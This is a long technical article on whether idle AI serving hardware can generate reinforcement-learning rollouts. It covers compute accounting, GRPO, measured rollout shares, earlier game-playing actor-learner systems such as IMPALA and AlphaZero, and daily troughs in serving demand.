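# Does reinforcement learning turn AI serving hardware into a training resource?

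## What do serving, pretraining and reinforcement learning each ask of the hardware?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a company that builds one needs computers for both training and serving. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model to answer users. Both jobs run on accelerators, chips designed for huge amounts of parallel arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and the score on each attempt guides changes to its weights. It also involves the kind of work done in serving, because the model has to generate the text of each attempt.

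Patel and AJ (2025) reported in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a June article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that at least one AI laboratory was already using underutilized inference clusters to generate synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training. They called this compute effectively free because a company has to size its serving fleet, the accelerators that answer users' requests, for peak demand, so it has already paid for the machines that sit idle the rest of the time. Using those machines still adds to the electricity bill, since a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. Patel and AJ did not name the laboratory or say how many machines it used or how much the data helped, and the case is unconfirmed. They also wrote that the largest data centers remain necessary for pretraining, the long first stage of training.

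### Counting the arithmetic

A model handles text as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. In a forward pass, it multiplies tokens by the weights in its layers and produces a probability for every possible next token. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the result. Software called an optimizer then adjusts the weights.

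The usual compute estimates come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations because it calculates how the result depends on both the weights and the intermediate values passing between layers, and each of those calculations takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass. A full training pass therefore takes about 6N operations per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses this factor of six.

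N here should mean active parameters, as in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, for example, has 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active. Its forward pass takes about 4.8 billion operations per token and a training pass about 14.4 billion, but the machines still have to hold all 16 billion parameters in memory.

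Both estimates are too low for long texts because they leave out most of the computation for attention, the operation by which each token uses information from the tokens before it. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this computation because they worked with texts of 1,024 tokens. By their formula, in a model whose layers are 5,120 numbers wide, it is less than 2% of the 2N at that length. At 65,536 tokens, which some reinforcement learning runs now allow, it is slightly larger than 2N.

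### Serving

In the first phase of serving a request, called prefill, the model processes the whole request in parallel. In the second, called decode, it generates its answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each, because every token depends on the ones before it. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the serving software stores the intermediate results that attention needs from earlier tokens (their "keys" and "values") in the KV cache.

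Prefill and decode both take about 2N operations per token, but decode needs many simultaneous requests to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains why, using Google's TPU v5e as an example. That chip can perform 197 trillion operations a second but read only about 820 billion bytes a second from its main memory, or about 240 operations for each byte read. If each weight takes up two bytes, the chip has to use every weight it reads on about 240 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. A single prompt of a few hundred tokens is enough to reach that point. Decode handles only one new token per request at each step, so it would need about 240 requests in progress at once.

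Memory usually runs out first. In the chapter's example, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 takes up 26 gigabytes, and the KV cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes another 6.7 gigabytes. Eight TPU v5e chips have room for eight such texts but not quite for sixteen. Adding memory would have a limited effect, because the chips must read every text's cache at every step. The theoretical output of the eight chips rises from about 200 tokens a second with one text to 659 with eight, and would reach only 964 with 240. A cache a fifth of the size would raise the output with 240 texts to around 4,500 tokens a second, and later Llama models did shrink their caches. Large models still need a lot of memory for the cache. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts the cache of Llama-3.1-405B at 500 kilobytes per token, or about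 16 gigabytes for a text of 32,768 tokens.

Decode therefore leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, simulated an Nvidia H100 with half its cores removed and found that decode was only 22% slower.

Serving users also requires responses in seconds or less, whereas training takes weeks, according to Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. They add that large models no longer fit on one chip, so serving needs a network between chips. Decode sends small, frequent messages over that network, for which delay matters more than bandwidth, but the designers of training supercomputers aimed mainly at bandwidth. Ma and Patterson exempt batch and offline inference from the need for quick responses, and the same reasoning applies to training rollouts because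 no user is waiting to read them.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The text supplies the correct token at every position, so the model doesn't have to generate anything and the chips can process all the positions in a document in parallel. The work resembles prefill with a backward pass added, and arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth tends to limit its speed.

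Pretraining needs far more memory than serving does. For a 13-billion-parameter model, How To Scale Your Model estimates that training takes about 40 gigabytes for the parameters, 100 gigabytes for the optimizer's records and around 2.5 terabytes for the intermediate values that the backward pass needs. Serving the same model takes 26 gigabytes for the weights, plus the KV cache. Engineers spread the training load over many chips, which need a very fast network because they must combine their gradients before each update. Patel and AJ describe pretraining as occupying several tens of thousands of GPUs at once.

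Pretraining doesn't involve generating text, so a serving machine that only runs a model forward can't contribute to the run itself. At most, it can generate some of the training text beforehand.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the dataset supplies only the tasks, and the system has to produce its own training signal. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides such a system into a generator, an environment and a trainer. The generator runs the model forward to produce rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task. The environment gives each rollout a reward, for instance by running the code the model wrote and counting the tests it passes. The trainer uses the rollouts and rewards to compute gradients and update the weights.

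The standard reinforcement learning method in open-source work is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need the second model.

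Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 times 23?" and the group has four rollouts. The generator reads the prompt once (prefill) and writes four separate solutions (decode), which end in 391, 381, 401 and 371. A verifier, here a simple program that compares each answer with the correct one, gives the first rollout a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average reward of the group is 0.25. The advantage of a rollout is its reward relative to that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

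advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation here is about 0.43, so the correct rollout's advantage is 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong rollout's advantage is −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58.

The trainer now runs the four rollouts through the model again, forward and backward. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a rollout carries that rollout's advantage, so the gradient points toward weights that make the tokens of the correct solution more probable and those of the wrong solutions less probable. For each token, the trainer computes the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated it, and clips this ratio to limit how far one group can move the model. It also adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which requires another forward pass through that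 copy. After the update, the trainer sends the new weights to the generator, and the next step begins.

If all four answers had been correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them. This is one reason the method uses so much generated text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO often samples far more answers per prompt than PPO because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others for the same prompt. Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 rollouts as the usual group size, and 64 for a hard task such as writing low-level GPU code.

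DeepSeek published the settings of a full-size run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. That makes about 5.3 million rollouts in total, each limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. By the estimates above, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, but decoding uses chips so inefficiently that generation can take up much more of a run's machine time than those figures suggest.

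One half of the reinforcement learning step resembles serving, and the other resembles pretraining. DeepSeek's generator ran on vLLM, an open-source program that companies also use to serve models to the public, and did the same prefill and decode with the same kind of KV cache. The trainer's work was close to pretraining, with gradients, optimizer records and stored intermediate values. This split isn't specific to GRPO. PPO, which Patel and AJ expected the leading laboratories to keep using in private variants, also learns from the model's own attempts and so needs a generator just as much.

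### What "training resource" can mean

If a company runs training steps of 512 rollouts and its serving fleet generates 128 of them during a quiet night, the fleet is a training resource in the sense that *it does part of the work of a training run*. This is the easiest sense to satisfy, because a single useful rollout would be enough.

The serving fleet saves a company money if it replaces machines that the run would otherwise need. For example, those 128 rollouts might allow the company to give up a quarter of the accelerators it had set aside for generation. If the serving fleet is quiet for only six hours a day, the company may have to keep the dedicated machines for the other eighteen, and then the saving is much smaller than the rollout count implies. If the trainer was already the slowest part, the extra rollouts just wait to be processed.

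The company could also keep all of its dedicated machines and add the fleet's rollouts to theirs. The fleet should then be judged by whether it makes the finished model more capable. More attempts may help the model learn things it would otherwise have missed, but they add nothing on problems that it always solves or never solves. A fleet could do a large share of the work and save a good deal of money without improving the finished model.

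If Patel and AJ are right, the laboratory they described is an example of serving machines doing part of the work. Calling the compute free suggests that it also replaced something the laboratory would have had to pay for, but they gave no figures for that and didn't report how much better the resulting model was.

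## How much of a reinforcement learning run is generation?

Published estimates of how much of a reinforcement learning run goes into generating rollouts range from about a quarter to more than 90%. They differ so widely partly because some are shares of time, some are shares of GPUs and some are shares of arithmetic operations.

Suppose a company has 16 GPUs that all generate rollouts for 42 minutes and then all train on them for 18. Generation takes 70% of the time and 70% of the GPU-hours, but only 25% of the arithmetic, because generating a token requires about 2N operations and training on it about 6N. The company could instead have 12 GPUs generate continuously while the other four train. Both jobs would then last the whole run, so the share of time would no longer be informative. Generation would use 75% of the GPUs but still only 25% of the arithmetic.

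Rollouts' share of training time is easily confused with their share of computational resources. *SortedRL* (2026) says that rollouts dominate "the training duration", then immediately claims that they can consume 70% of "the computational resources".

### Time

Most of the high figures are shares of time in synchronous runs, in which the trainer waits for every rollout in the batch to finish. For *ROSE*, a paper on running rollouts on serving GPUs, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed five steps of such runs on 16 Nvidia H800s. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on FrozenLake, a small grid game, and a 32-billion-parameter version on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Responses could be up to 32,000 tokens long. Rollouts took more than 70% of the time.

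*RollPacker*, by an overlapping team (Gao, Zhao and colleagues), reports similar shares for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 32 H800s. Rollouts took 72% of the time for math, 66% for code and 71% for tasks that another model graded. The training stage took 21% to 23%, and scoring the rollouts took the rest.

The evidence for "over 90%" is weaker. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses that figure to motivate a method for speeding up rollouts, but credits it to the developers of OpenRLHF, an open-source training program, and gives no breakdown of its own. The OpenRLHF figures vary. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a measurement of 80% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Nvidia A100s, and the project's documentation, *Architecture Foundation*, also gives roughly 80%. A vLLM blog post (2025) gives "up to 90%" for models that write long chains of reasoning. Ninety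 percent is therefore plausible for runs with very long outputs, but too high to assume by default.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes its own tests, reports lower numbers. Rollouts took 49% of the time over the first 60 steps of a synchronous run with prompts from real serving traffic. The share rose to 58% on a variant with longer reasoning. Gholipour and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results to the shorter responses in their tests. Many researchers who report 70% or more are also presenting ways to make rollouts faster, which gives them a reason to test workloads where rollouts are slow.

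Generation can take most of a run's time but a much smaller share of its GPU-hours. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, only four of the run's 16 GPUs generated text. Generation took 263 of the 471 seconds, or 56%. The stages ran one after another, so generation used a quarter of the GPUs for 56% of the time, which is about 14% of the GPU-hours set aside for the run.

### GPUs

For their June 2026 article, Chen and colleagues did four runs with separate trainer and generator GPUs. All four used coding tasks in which the model edits files and runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The runs were asynchronous, meaning the generator could keep working while the trainer updated the weights, but the trainer still spent much of its time waiting for rollouts.

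| Model | Trainer GPUs | Generator GPUs | Generator's share of GPUs | Time trainer spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64 | 192 | 75% | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 50% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32, later 48 | 24 | 43%, later 33% | 30–60% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, second run | 32 | 64 | 67% | 60% |

In the first run, the model wrote long responses of very uneven length. To avoid waiting for the slowest, the generator started more rollouts than the trainer needed. Once it had enough, it discarded the unfinished or failed ones, which made up 60% of the rollouts it started. The trainer could process 2.75 rollouts a second while it was working, but the generator delivered only 1.95. At those rates, keeping 64 trainer GPUs busy would take about 270 generator GPUs, assuming output grows in proportion to the number of generator GPUs.

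In the GLM-5 run, by contrast, all of the model's attempts succeeded for an average of 55% of the tasks. The system filtered out those groups of rollouts because they contained nothing to learn from. The number of tool calls also rose from 20 to 51 over the run, which made each rollout longer. The trainer could process usable rollouts five times as fast as the generator delivered them.

The third run allowed rollouts of up to 128,000 tokens, and 3% to 8% of them reached that limit. One straggler, a rollout that finishes long after the rest, took about 7,500 seconds. In the fourth run, the system saved unfinished rollouts and resumed them later, but the trainer still waited 60% of the time.

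Since the generator was the bottleneck in all four runs, the GPU shares in the table are lower than a balanced run would have needed. They also reflect choices that Chen and colleagues made before each run. *AREAL-DTA* offers a cleaner comparison, because it covers a range of divisions of the same eight GPUs. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) models the speed of the whole run as that of its slower half:

run speed = min(T_train × n_train / n, T_roll × n_roll / n)

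Here T_train and T_roll are the speeds that training and generation would reach with all n GPUs, and n_train and n_roll are the numbers of GPUs that each actually has. With AReaL, an existing system, the best split of eight GPUs was two for generation and six for training. The new software let the trainer process text shared by several rollouts only once, as the generator already did. This sped up training, and the best split became five GPUs for generation and three for training, with both a 1.7-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter model. Generation's share of the GPUs rose from 25% to 63%, although generation itself had not become slower.

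### Operations

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on the Composer 2 coding model at the software company Cursor, called it a "myth" that reinforcement learning takes far more operations for inference than for training. He blamed the impression on open-source inference engines, which he described as very unoptimized.

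He argues that a training pass takes as much compute as three forward passes, while generating the same text takes as much as one. If both jobs fully used their GPUs, generation would need a third as many as training. A run with 64 training GPUs would need about 21 more for generation, or about a quarter of the total.

His claim about the operations is consistent with the usual accounting. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same 2N and 6N, which makes generation 25% of the total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds 2N for a forward pass through a reference model, which lowers generation's share to 20%. These shares are calculated from a formula, assuming that every token passes through the generator once and that the trainer uses every rollout once.

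Cassano gave no measurements from Cursor's own run to show that generation can reach the efficiency he described. He was speaking alongside Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, whose inference engine Cursor uses instead of an open-source one. Cassano's claim about operations is well supported, but his claim about GPUs depends on how close real systems can come to using the hardware fully.

### From one third to three times

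The first of Chen and colleagues' runs had three generator GPUs for every trainer GPU, nine times Cassano's ratio. Discarded rollouts explain part of the difference. If the generator keeps 40% of its rollouts, it has to produce 2.5 tokens for each one the trainer uses:

2N / 0.4 = 5N operations per token used

This estimate assumes that the discarded rollouts were as long as the others. The real figure would be lower if the generator stopped most of them early, and higher if they were already longer than the completed ones. With 5N operations for generation and 6N for training, generation accounts for about 45% of the total. Generation would need more operations than training only if the generator discarded over two thirds of its tokens.

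On Cassano's assumption of full use, 5N would call for about 53 generator GPUs. The run had 192 and still couldn't keep the trainer busy. Dividing the operations by the number of GPUs shows why:

trainer: 6N × 2.75 / 64 ≈ 0.26N

generator: 5N × 1.95 / 192 ≈ 0.05N

These figures are in operations per second per GPU, multiplied by the length of a rollout, which is the same for the trainer and the generator. While it was working, each trainer GPU performed about five times as many operations per second as each generator GPU. The trainer ran at only 10.5% of its theoretical speed, so the generator was far from full use.

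Much of the gap comes from the memory limits on decode, and stragglers widen it. In the *ROSE* tests, three quarters of the rollouts finished within the first 30% of the rollout stage, and the remaining GPUs then had less and less to do. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in synchronous runs on several kinds of GPU. Waiting for stragglers wasted 13% to 30% of all GPU-hours, and decoding too few texts at once wasted another 2.5% to 9.8%. *TIDE* compared decoding with the best speed a single GPU could reach on the whole batch, so these losses are in addition to the memory limit that decode faces even with a large batch.

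Rollouts with many turns can also increase the number of operations. The 2N estimate assumes that the generator keeps the KV cache between turns. Suppose a rollout has ten turns of equal length and the system loses the cache after each one. The generator then processes one turn of text, then two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55 turns instead of 10. That raises the number of operations per token from 2N to 11N, well above the 6N for training. Real systems try to avoid this. Gao and colleagues found that reusing the cache raised rollout throughput by up to 3.4 times when GPUs were scarce. But Cassano's "myth" could become true for a badly managed run with many tool calls.

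### What a serving fleet could take over

The useful measure for serving hardware is the number of GPU-hours that generation takes, because a serving fleet could supply those hours. Generation's share of operations roughly indicates how many of those hours better software could save.

In the math run in *RollPacker*, rollouts took 72 of every 100 seconds, training 23 and scoring 5. If generation were twice as fast, it would take 36 seconds out of 64, or 56%. If it performed operations as fast as training did, it would take about 8 seconds out of 36, or just over a fifth. All the stages used the same pool of GPUs, so generation's share of GPU-hours would fall in roughly the same way.

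Software has already changed generation's share of the running time. Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF, which generates text with vLLM, with their own tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat, an older training program. With a 7-billion-parameter model, generation took 590 seconds in DeepSpeed-Chat and 263 in OpenRLHF, and its share of the time fell from 69% to 56%, even though OpenRLHF used only four of the 16 GPUs for it. With a 70-billion-parameter model, generation was also faster in OpenRLHF, but its share rose from 33% to 50% because the other stages sped up even more. The two programs also spread their models across the GPUs differently, so the improvements can't all be attributed to vLLM.

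Better scheduling can recover some of the time lost to stragglers. APRIL starts twice as many rollouts as the trainer needs, stops when enough have finished, and saves the unfinished ones to continue in the next step. Zhou and colleagues tested it on math problems with two small Qwen3 models, using eight GPUs. APRIL increased tokens generated per second by 24% to 44% with GRPO and by 8% to 11% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Accuracy was mostly unchanged and sometimes higher, although about 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from rollouts begun under older weights.

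A trainer can also use each rollout more than once. *REVO* (2026) does this in distillation, in which a small model learns from the output probabilities of a larger one. Using each batch of rollouts for ten updates reduced generation's share of the time from about 70% to 32%. Part of that drop comes from the extra time spent on training, and the result may not hold for reinforcement learning with rewards.

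If better software makes generation more efficient, a run needs fewer GPU-hours from the serving fleet. Each spare GPU would also generate more rollouts, so the same number of idle GPUs could cover a larger part of the run. Longer reasoning, more tool calls and faster trainers all raise generation's share again.

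## Did game-playing systems already split acting from learning?

In the 2010s, researchers training neural networks to play games were already separating generation from training, in components they called actors and learners. In the usual design, which *Launchpad* (2021) summarizes, many actors play at once, each with its own copy of the policy, the network that chooses the actions. They send records of their play to a learner, which computes gradients and updates the weights, and they periodically fetch the new weights. Actors correspond to the generator in a language-model run, and learners to the trainer. Some papers on language-model systems cite this work. *PipelineRL* (2025), for example, cites IMPALA and SEED RL, two of the designs described below.

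### From Gorila to IMPALA

In 2015, a method called DQN could learn to play an Atari game from the screen image, but each game took 12 to 14 days of training on a GPU. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes Gorila, a system that sped up training by dividing the work among actors, learners and a "parameter server" that held the central copy of the weights. The software allowed any number of actors and learners, but the experiments paired each of 100 actors with its own learner and store of past play. The central copy was spread over another 31 machines. On most of the 49 games tested, Gorila reached DQN's single-GPU score about ten times faster.

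A year later, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) moved acting and learning back onto one computer. In its method, A3C, each thread of a 16-core processor played its own copy of the game and computed its own gradients. All the threads shared one set of weights, so no data had to cross a network. A3C beat the best earlier Atari results in half the training time, without a GPU. Acting and learning did not have to be split when the neural networks were this small.

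A3C was too slow to learn dozens of harder tasks at once. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) separated acting from learning again and gave each its own hardware. Ordinary processors (CPUs) ran the 3D games and the actors' copies of the network, while a GPU trained the network on large batches of their play. With 500 CPUs and one GPU, IMPALA processed 250,000 frames a second. A3C processed about 50,000 on 200 CPUs, so IMPALA processed about twice as many per CPU. On a set of 30 tasks, IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach a score that took A3C 7.5 days.

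### V-trace

IMPALA's actors fetched new weights before each stretch of play, but the learner could make several updates before that play reached it. The data then came from an older policy than the one the learner was improving. Espeholt and colleagues corrected for this with a method called V-trace, which compares how likely the two policies were to take the same action:

ρ = min(ρ̄, π(a|x) / μ(a|x))

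Here π(a|x) is the probability that the learner's current policy gives to action a in situation x, μ(a|x) is the probability under the actor's older policy, and ρ̄ is a ceiling on the ratio π(a|x)/μ(a|x). Suppose the actor turned left when its policy gave that action a probability of 0.5, and the current policy gives it 0.1. The ratio is 0.2, so the step counts for a fifth of its normal weight. If the current policy gave it 0.9, the ratio would be 1.8, and a ceiling of 1 would cut it to 1.

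The learner also keeps an estimate V(x) of how much reward will follow from each situation. V-trace computes a better target v for that estimate, working backward from the end of the stretch of play:

v(now) = V(now) + ρ × [reward + γV(next) − V(now)] + γc × [v(next) − V(next)]

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The first bracket measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the learner predicted. The last term carries corrections back from later steps, and c is the same probability ratio with its own ceiling. Without that ceiling, the product of the ratios could become very large over a long stretch. For example, twenty ratios of 1.8 in a row multiply to more than 127,000.

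The ceiling on ρ introduces an error, because the estimates settle on the value of a policy between the old one and the current one. The ceiling on c affects only how fast they settle. Espeholt and colleagues tried ceilings of 1, 10 and 100 for ρ and found that 1 worked best.

The IMPALA paper also compared V-trace with no correction on five 3D tasks. In a laser-tag game, the average score was 31.3 with V-trace and 5.0 without it, but in a maze task the scores were closer, at 46.8 and 40.3. When half of each training batch came from older, stored play, the V-trace scores rose on all five tasks and the uncorrected scores fell on all five. A simpler correction, which applied the ratio only when updating the policy, beat V-trace on two tasks with fresh data but on only one when older data was mixed in. Language-model trainers have the same problem with old rollouts, and GRPO's clipped ratio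 compares token probabilities in much the same way.

### Moving inference off the CPUs

IMPALA ran the policy on CPUs, which was practical because even its larger network had only 1.6 million parameters. IMPALA also had to send new weights to every actor. The 2022 survey *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that this traffic becomes a serious problem with very large networks.

Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues (2019), in *SEED RL*, moved inference to the learner's accelerators. The actors' CPUs ran only the game, sending each observation to the central machine and waiting for an action, so the weights no longer had to travel to the actors. According to the survey, this cut costs by 40% to 80% in tests on Atari and other games, but every action requires a round trip over the network. Language-model agents work similarly when their sandboxes call a model on other machines, although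 SEED RL kept its model next to the trainer, while a serving fleet may be far from it.

Some later systems divided a single machine between acting and learning. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020) used two of a machine's eight TPU cores to choose actions and the other six to compute updates. Cassano's argument gives the same one-to-three ratio for language models, although eight cores can be divided in only a few ways.

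OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in 2019, had the layout closest to a modern language-model run. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how CPUs ran the game while a separate pool of GPUs chose the actions. A second pool, of up to 1,536 GPUs, computed gradients and averaged them before each update. After every 32 updates, the second pool published new weights to a central store, and the first pool fetched them from there.

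A game could take two hours. At first the system sent training data only when a game ended, by which time the learner had made thousands of updates. Berner and colleagues wrote that the resulting gradients were "often useless or destructive", and they switched to sending data about once a minute. In small-scale tests early in training, data about eight versions old, a lag of only a few minutes, still slowed learning considerably.

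Reusing game data was a poor substitute for generating new data. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of training. However, generating more data had diminishing returns. Making each batch eight times as large, with correspondingly more hardware, made early training only about 2.5 times as fast.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the clearest early case of inference hardware contributing to training. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go separately, starting each time from random play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Google had designed the first generation only to run networks that were already trained, while the second could also train them.

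AlphaZero played both sides of each game. Before every move, it ran 800 simulations. Each one followed a promising line of play to a new position, where the network estimated which moves were good and who was likely to win. AlphaZero then chose a move with probability proportional to how often the simulations had tried it.

When the game ended, the result was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The trainer adjusted the network so that its predicted results came closer to the actual ones and its move probabilities came closer to the search's choices. The search usually chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so the inference run during self-play produced useful training data. The self-play chips then used the latest weights for new games. AlphaGo Zero, the preceding Go program, had replaced the weights used for self-play only when a new version beat the best previous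 one by a set margin.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training. The full run lasted nine hours and included 44 million games. Silver and colleagues don't report how much of the arithmetic went into generating those games, but their other figures allow an estimate. It assumes 80 moves per game, which Berner and colleagues give as typical for chess, and counts a training pass as three forward passes:

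generation: 44 million games × 80 moves × 800 simulations ≈ 2.8 trillion forward passes

training: 700,000 steps × 4,096 positions × 3 ≈ 8.6 billion forward passes

Generation therefore took roughly 300 times as many operations as training. The reported times fit this estimate. AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds to choose a chess move, so 5,000 chips, each working on one move at a time, would have needed about 7.8 hours to play all the games. For Go, the same calculation with 21 million games, about 150 moves per game and 200 milliseconds per move gives 35 hours, close to the reported 34.

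Chips designed only for inference did almost all the arithmetic in AlphaZero's training, so they were clearly a training resource in the sense that they did part of the work. They also replaced other hardware, since the 64 training TPUs could not have generated that many games in nine hours.

AlphaZero's ratio of acting to learning compute doesn't apply to language models, because AlphaZero used about 800 forward passes to produce each training position, while a language model uses one to produce each token. A system that generated hundreds of rollouts for each one it trained on would come closer to AlphaZero's ratio.

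### What was easier with games

The game-playing systems had far fewer weights to send than a large language model does. The layer sizes that Nair and colleagues give imply that Gorila's network had about 1.7 million parameters, few enough for every actor to fetch the latest weights before each action. OpenAI Five had 159 million. Qwen3-235B, which Chen and colleagues used in three of their runs, has 235 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the three models are about 3 megabytes, 318 megabytes and 470 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, sending one copy would take about 3 milliseconds for Gorila, a quarter of a second for OpenAI Five and more than six minutes for Qwen3-235B.

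AlphaZero's network had 20 residual blocks, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games. The finished player ran on a single machine with four TPUs. Large language models don't fit on one chip, so a few idle chips scattered around a serving fleet may not be enough to run even one generator.

Board games also have exact rules. AlphaZero could simulate any move perfectly and score every finished game with very little computation. Scoring a coding rollout requires running the code in a sandbox, and the verifier can be wrong. Dota 2 was harder to simulate than chess because running the game required many CPUs and its publisher changed the rules during the ten months of training, but the winner was still clear.

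Finally, the game researchers could largely reserve their actors for training. Silver and colleagues don't say whether the 5,000 TPUs had served Google's users before the run, and nothing in their account suggests that the chips did so during it. Gorila, by contrast, ran on a cluster that was also handling other tasks, so Nair and colleagues had to allow for machines that slowed down or disappeared. For example, the parameter server discarded any gradient that it received too late. A training run could therefore cope with unreliable, shared machines as early as 2015. But Nair and colleagues don't say that the other tasks included answering users, which would have required returning the machines within seconds when demand rose.

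## How much serving capacity stands idle, and when?

A company sizes its serving fleet for the busiest moments because demand can rise faster than it can add machines. *MOLT* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that starting another copy of a model takes up to several minutes, while the KV cache of a running copy can triple in ten seconds. If the company waited for a rush before adding GPUs, requests would queue and it would miss its service-level objective, the response time it has promised.

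Sizing for peak demand leaves three kinds of slack. Whole machines may sit idle for hours at night. The company also keeps some capacity free at all hours for bursts that last seconds or minutes. And a GPU that is serving users may still have unused memory and idle arithmetic units. The kind of slack determines how long a training rollout could run before users need the hardware back.

### Daily troughs

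The clearest account from a company that both trains and serves large models is DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a file from its public code repository. It covers the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models occupied 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average, where a node is a server with eight H800 GPUs. During peak daytime hours, DeepSeek used all its nodes for serving. At night it served from fewer and gave the others to research and training. If the peak was the size of the fleet, the freed capacity was:

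(278 − 226.75) nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours ≈ 9,840 GPU-hours a day

That is 18% of the fleet's capacity, or the equivalent of 410 GPUs running around the clock. Most of the slack comes at night, so more GPUs are free then than the average of 410. If all of it fell within eight hours, about 1,230 of the 2,224 GPUs would be free during that time.

DeepSeek is a firmer example than the unnamed laboratory in the SemiAnalysis article because the company itself describes using serving machines for training. It doesn't say how the freed nodes were divided between research and training, or whether they generated rollouts. A node that has stopped serving can do any training work, including weight updates if its network is fast enough. DeepSeek's serving nodes already worked in large groups, with each decode unit spread over 18 nodes.

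Published records of user requests, called traces, suggest larger swings. In the busiest period of a week, Yang and colleagues found, load reached 4.1 times the average in BurstGPT, a public trace, and 3.0 and 1.7 times the average in Microsoft Azure's traces of coding and conversation services. In a 24-hour Microsoft trace, Gao and colleagues found that the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. If a fleet is just large enough for the peak, and the hardware it needs is proportional to load, its idle share is:

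idle share = 1 − average load / peak load

| Trace | Period | Peak divided by average | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BurstGPT | one week | 4.1 | 76% |
| Azure, coding | one week | 3.0 | 67% |
| Azure, conversation | one week | 1.7 | 41% |
| Microsoft, by minute | 24 hours | 1.7 | 41% |
| DeepSeek, nodes in use | 24 hours | 1.23 | 18% |

DeepSeek's share is lower partly because it counts nodes, and a company doesn't remove a node every time requests dip. Service size also matters, because demand has sharper peaks when there are fewer users to offset each other. BurstGPT contains only 5.29 million requests over four months, so the high ratios are a poor guide to a leading laboratory's fleet.

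The daily cycle is well established. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin et al., 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests to a platform hosting thousands of models, from April 2025 to April 2026. Traffic fell overnight and at weekends throughout the year. Total volume rose until late summer and autumn, then declined into early 2026, so the idle capacity in a fleet of fixed size would also have varied with the season.

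Companies can plan around the cycle. In *WarmServe* (2025), a simple method using traffic from previous days and recent traffic predicted the peak in each five-minute window with an average accuracy of 92.7% across four sets of traces. Small prediction errors still matter for serving, so companies need spare capacity even during the day.

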